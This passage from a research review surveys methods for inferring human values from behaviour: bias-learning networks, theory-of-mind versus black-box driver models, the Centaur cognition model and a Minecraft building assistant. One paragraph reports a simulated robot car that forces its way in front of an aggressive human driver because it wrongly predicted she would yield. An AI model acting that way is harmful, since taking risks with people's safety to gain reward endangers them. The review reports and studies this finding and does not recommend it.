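average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The number c describes how sharply the evidence favours the best-fitting rewards over nearby ones. Halving the model's average error halves the bound on the squared error in the rewards. The bound requires people's choices to respond sensibly to their rewards. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this requirement, but also gave a simple navigation problem that violates it.

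Hong and colleagues' bound, which shrinks to zero as the mistake about someone's patience does, is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny mistake of this kind can lead to a large error in the inferred values. That proof relies on different reward functions that the observed behaviour can't distinguish, such as the two for visiting a park. Hong and colleagues assume that there are no such ambiguities, so their bound applies to a learner that already knows enough to rule them out.

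They also ran experiments in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad. When the simulated players misunderstood the controls or were still learning the game, smaller errors in the learner's model of them led to smaller errors in the inferred position.

For a more realistic test, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. The learner began with a model of near-perfect play, and its estimates of the pad's position improved as the researchers gradually mixed the imitation network into that model. But the imitation network also stood in for the real players, so the learner's model was certain to end up exactly right.

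### Learning the biases from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a better model of people from data. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to a perfect planner.

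The experiments used six kinds of simulated people moving through grids with rewards and penalties. One kind planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. A neural network containing a rough planner learned how these people turned rewards into routes. It then inferred the rewards in new grids by searching for rewards that would explain the observed routes.

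Each learner had 8,000 demonstrations. The learner with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer those for the other 1,000. The learner that assumed near-perfect planning started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, averaged over the six kinds of people.

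| Learner | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Network that learns biases, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Network that learns biases, starting from a perfect planner | 87 | 86 |
| Network that learns biases, no extra assumption | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 |

On average, learning the biases did at least as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions. But the network that started from neither known rewards nor a perfect planner failed completely, because it could not resolve the mirror-image problem.

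Shah and colleagues replaced the network's rough planner with an exact one to measure how much the approximation hurt performance. For people who planned perfectly, the exact planner reached 98%, while the learning methods reached between 86% and 89%. The researchers concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. This holds for people without noise but not for those with noise, for whom the exact planner did far worse than the networks that learned biases with an extra assumption.

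### Theory of mind against a black box

Knowing some general facts about what people want can also reduce the data a machine needs. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways for a self-driving car to predict a human driver.

The theory-of-mind model assumed that the driver wanted to make progress, stay in her lane and avoid other cars, and it learned how much she cared about each. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted her movements without assuming anything about goals. Both first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road.

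In the test, the robot car approached two trucks that blocked its lane and the one to its right. It did best by moving into the left lane ahead of the driver, but this worked only if she slowed down to make room. The robot tried this from the start when it used the theory-of-mind model, because that model already included the driver's wish to avoid a collision, but it waited for her to pass when it used the black-box model.

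More data didn't always help the black-box model. Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed were not enough. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't work either, because it never tried to merge ahead of the driver and so never recorded her making room. The black-box model matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers added examples of the best possible merges, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A robot that learned by trial and error, without predicting the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

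In this first experiment, the simulated driver fitted the theory-of-mind model's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver, for example by adding blind spots, limiting its planning to one step ahead, or making it try to stay in front of the robot. With enough data, the black-box model matched the theory-of-mind model in most cases but never outperformed it. When the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on changed ones, the theory-of-mind model generally did better.

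But some of its success came from wrongly predicting that the aggressive driver would slow down, which led the robot to force its way in front of her. This gained the robot more reward over the whole drive, because its planner looked only a few steps ahead and would otherwise have been too cautious. The researchers expect that the black box would usually do better if it had enough of the right data.

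### Centaur and its critics

All of these learned models had narrow training data. Researchers now have much larger records of human choices, which could also correct the tendency of models such as GPT-4o to overestimate how rational people are.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Psych-101 contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Centaur predicted people's next responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, as its critics acknowledge in *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

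Centaur is worse at simulating people than at predicting their responses. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour it generates differs from human data, and concluded that it can't yet reliably stand in for participants. This may be because a model can use a person's real earlier responses when it predicts the next one, but has to build on its own responses, including any mistakes, when it simulates a whole session. Science (2025) also reported the complaint that Centaur can remember far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* covered later research suggesting that Centaur might just be very good at memorising patterns.

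Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that it could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same responses by different processes. Marcel Binz, who led the work, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, but that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories.

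Predicting people's choices accurately is not enough to learn their values, because an assistant that gave people whatever Centaur predicted they would choose might repeat their mistakes.

### Assistants that plan with a model of the user

A model of people can be more useful to an assistant if it takes the person's goal as an input. The assistant can then infer which goals would explain the person's actions, as an inverse planner does, but with a learned model of how people act. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant like this for a game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house out of blocks. The assistant can't see the plan of the house, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

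To model the builders, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. A transparent blueprint showed the people which house to build, so the researchers knew the goal in every session. These known goals are a practical version of the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

They then compared several models of how people build. Two were planners that built as efficiently as they could, one with some Boltzmann-like randomness. Others imitated the recorded actions, and a third group combined imitation with planning. The table includes one or two examples of each. Its middle column shows the error in predicting real people's actions, where lower is better, and the last column shows how much of a house the model completes alone in ten minutes.

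| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner without added randomness | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners were far too efficient and predicted people badly. The imitation model best predicted single actions, but its small errors added up over a session, and it fell well behind real builders. Combining planning with imitation predicted actions almost as well and built at nearly the same speed as people. In simulations, models of this combined type also produced the best assistants.

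The final assistant, trained with a combined model, learned to estimate which block belonged in each place and what the person would do next, then planned its actions accordingly. In simulations with houses it hadn't seen, it built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained mainly to predict the person's next action built about 2%.

The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert himself. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

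### Good predictions with the wrong values

Shah and colleagues' experiments provide the clearest evidence that how well a learner predicts people can differ from how well it understands what they want. The researchers also tested how well each learner predicted people's actions after the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same. The next table shows the results for people who planned perfectly.

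| Learner | Actions predicted correctly | Maximum reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no extra assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network, starting from a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The first network predicted people's behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted, while the exact planner predicted worst and learned the most. Some of the planner's errors may not reflect real mistakes, since people often had several equally good moves and it could pick a different one. This doesn't explain why the first network was almost useless for helping people despite predicting them so well. It had apparently learned the wrong rewards, along with a way of planning that still produced the right behaviour.

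Similarly, Horter and colleagues' reward models with a fixed β learned which answers the simulated evaluators would choose, but the language models trained on them got nearly every question wrong. In both cases, testing how well the learner predicted choices would not have revealed the failure.

A learner's conclusions about real people are much harder to check, because nobody has an independent record of their values. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulations. In the Lunar Lander and Minecraft studies, researchers avoided the problem by assigning people a goal, such as a pad to land on or a house to build. Such studies can show that a machine recovers an assigned goal, but people's own values may be vague, conflicting or unknown even to them.

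### How the results match the predictions

Most of the direct comparisons so far agree with the two views' predictions, but several come from only one simulated driving task.

| Prediction | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in model needs less behaviour | The black box needed about ten times as much data to match the theory-of-mind model | Simulated drivers |
| A built-in model copes better with new situations | The theory-of-mind model generally did better with changed drivers | Simulated drivers |
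| A built-in model fails when people make systematic mistakes | Assuming Boltzmann rationality could be worse than ignoring behaviour, but the theory-of-mind model coped with many wrong assumptions | Simulated people |
| A learned model captures real biases | Centaur and the Minecraft imitators predicted choices better than the models they were compared with | Real people |
| A learned model can use those biases to recover values | It could if it knew some rewards or started from a perfect planner | Simulated people |
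| A learned model fails when data are thin or behaviour is new | The black box never learned to merge from ordinary data, and the Minecraft imitators fell behind real builders | Simulated drivers and real people |

The results from real people mostly concern their actions rather than their goals. The main exception is the Minecraft assistant, which had to infer what people were trying to build. Its model combined planning with imitation.
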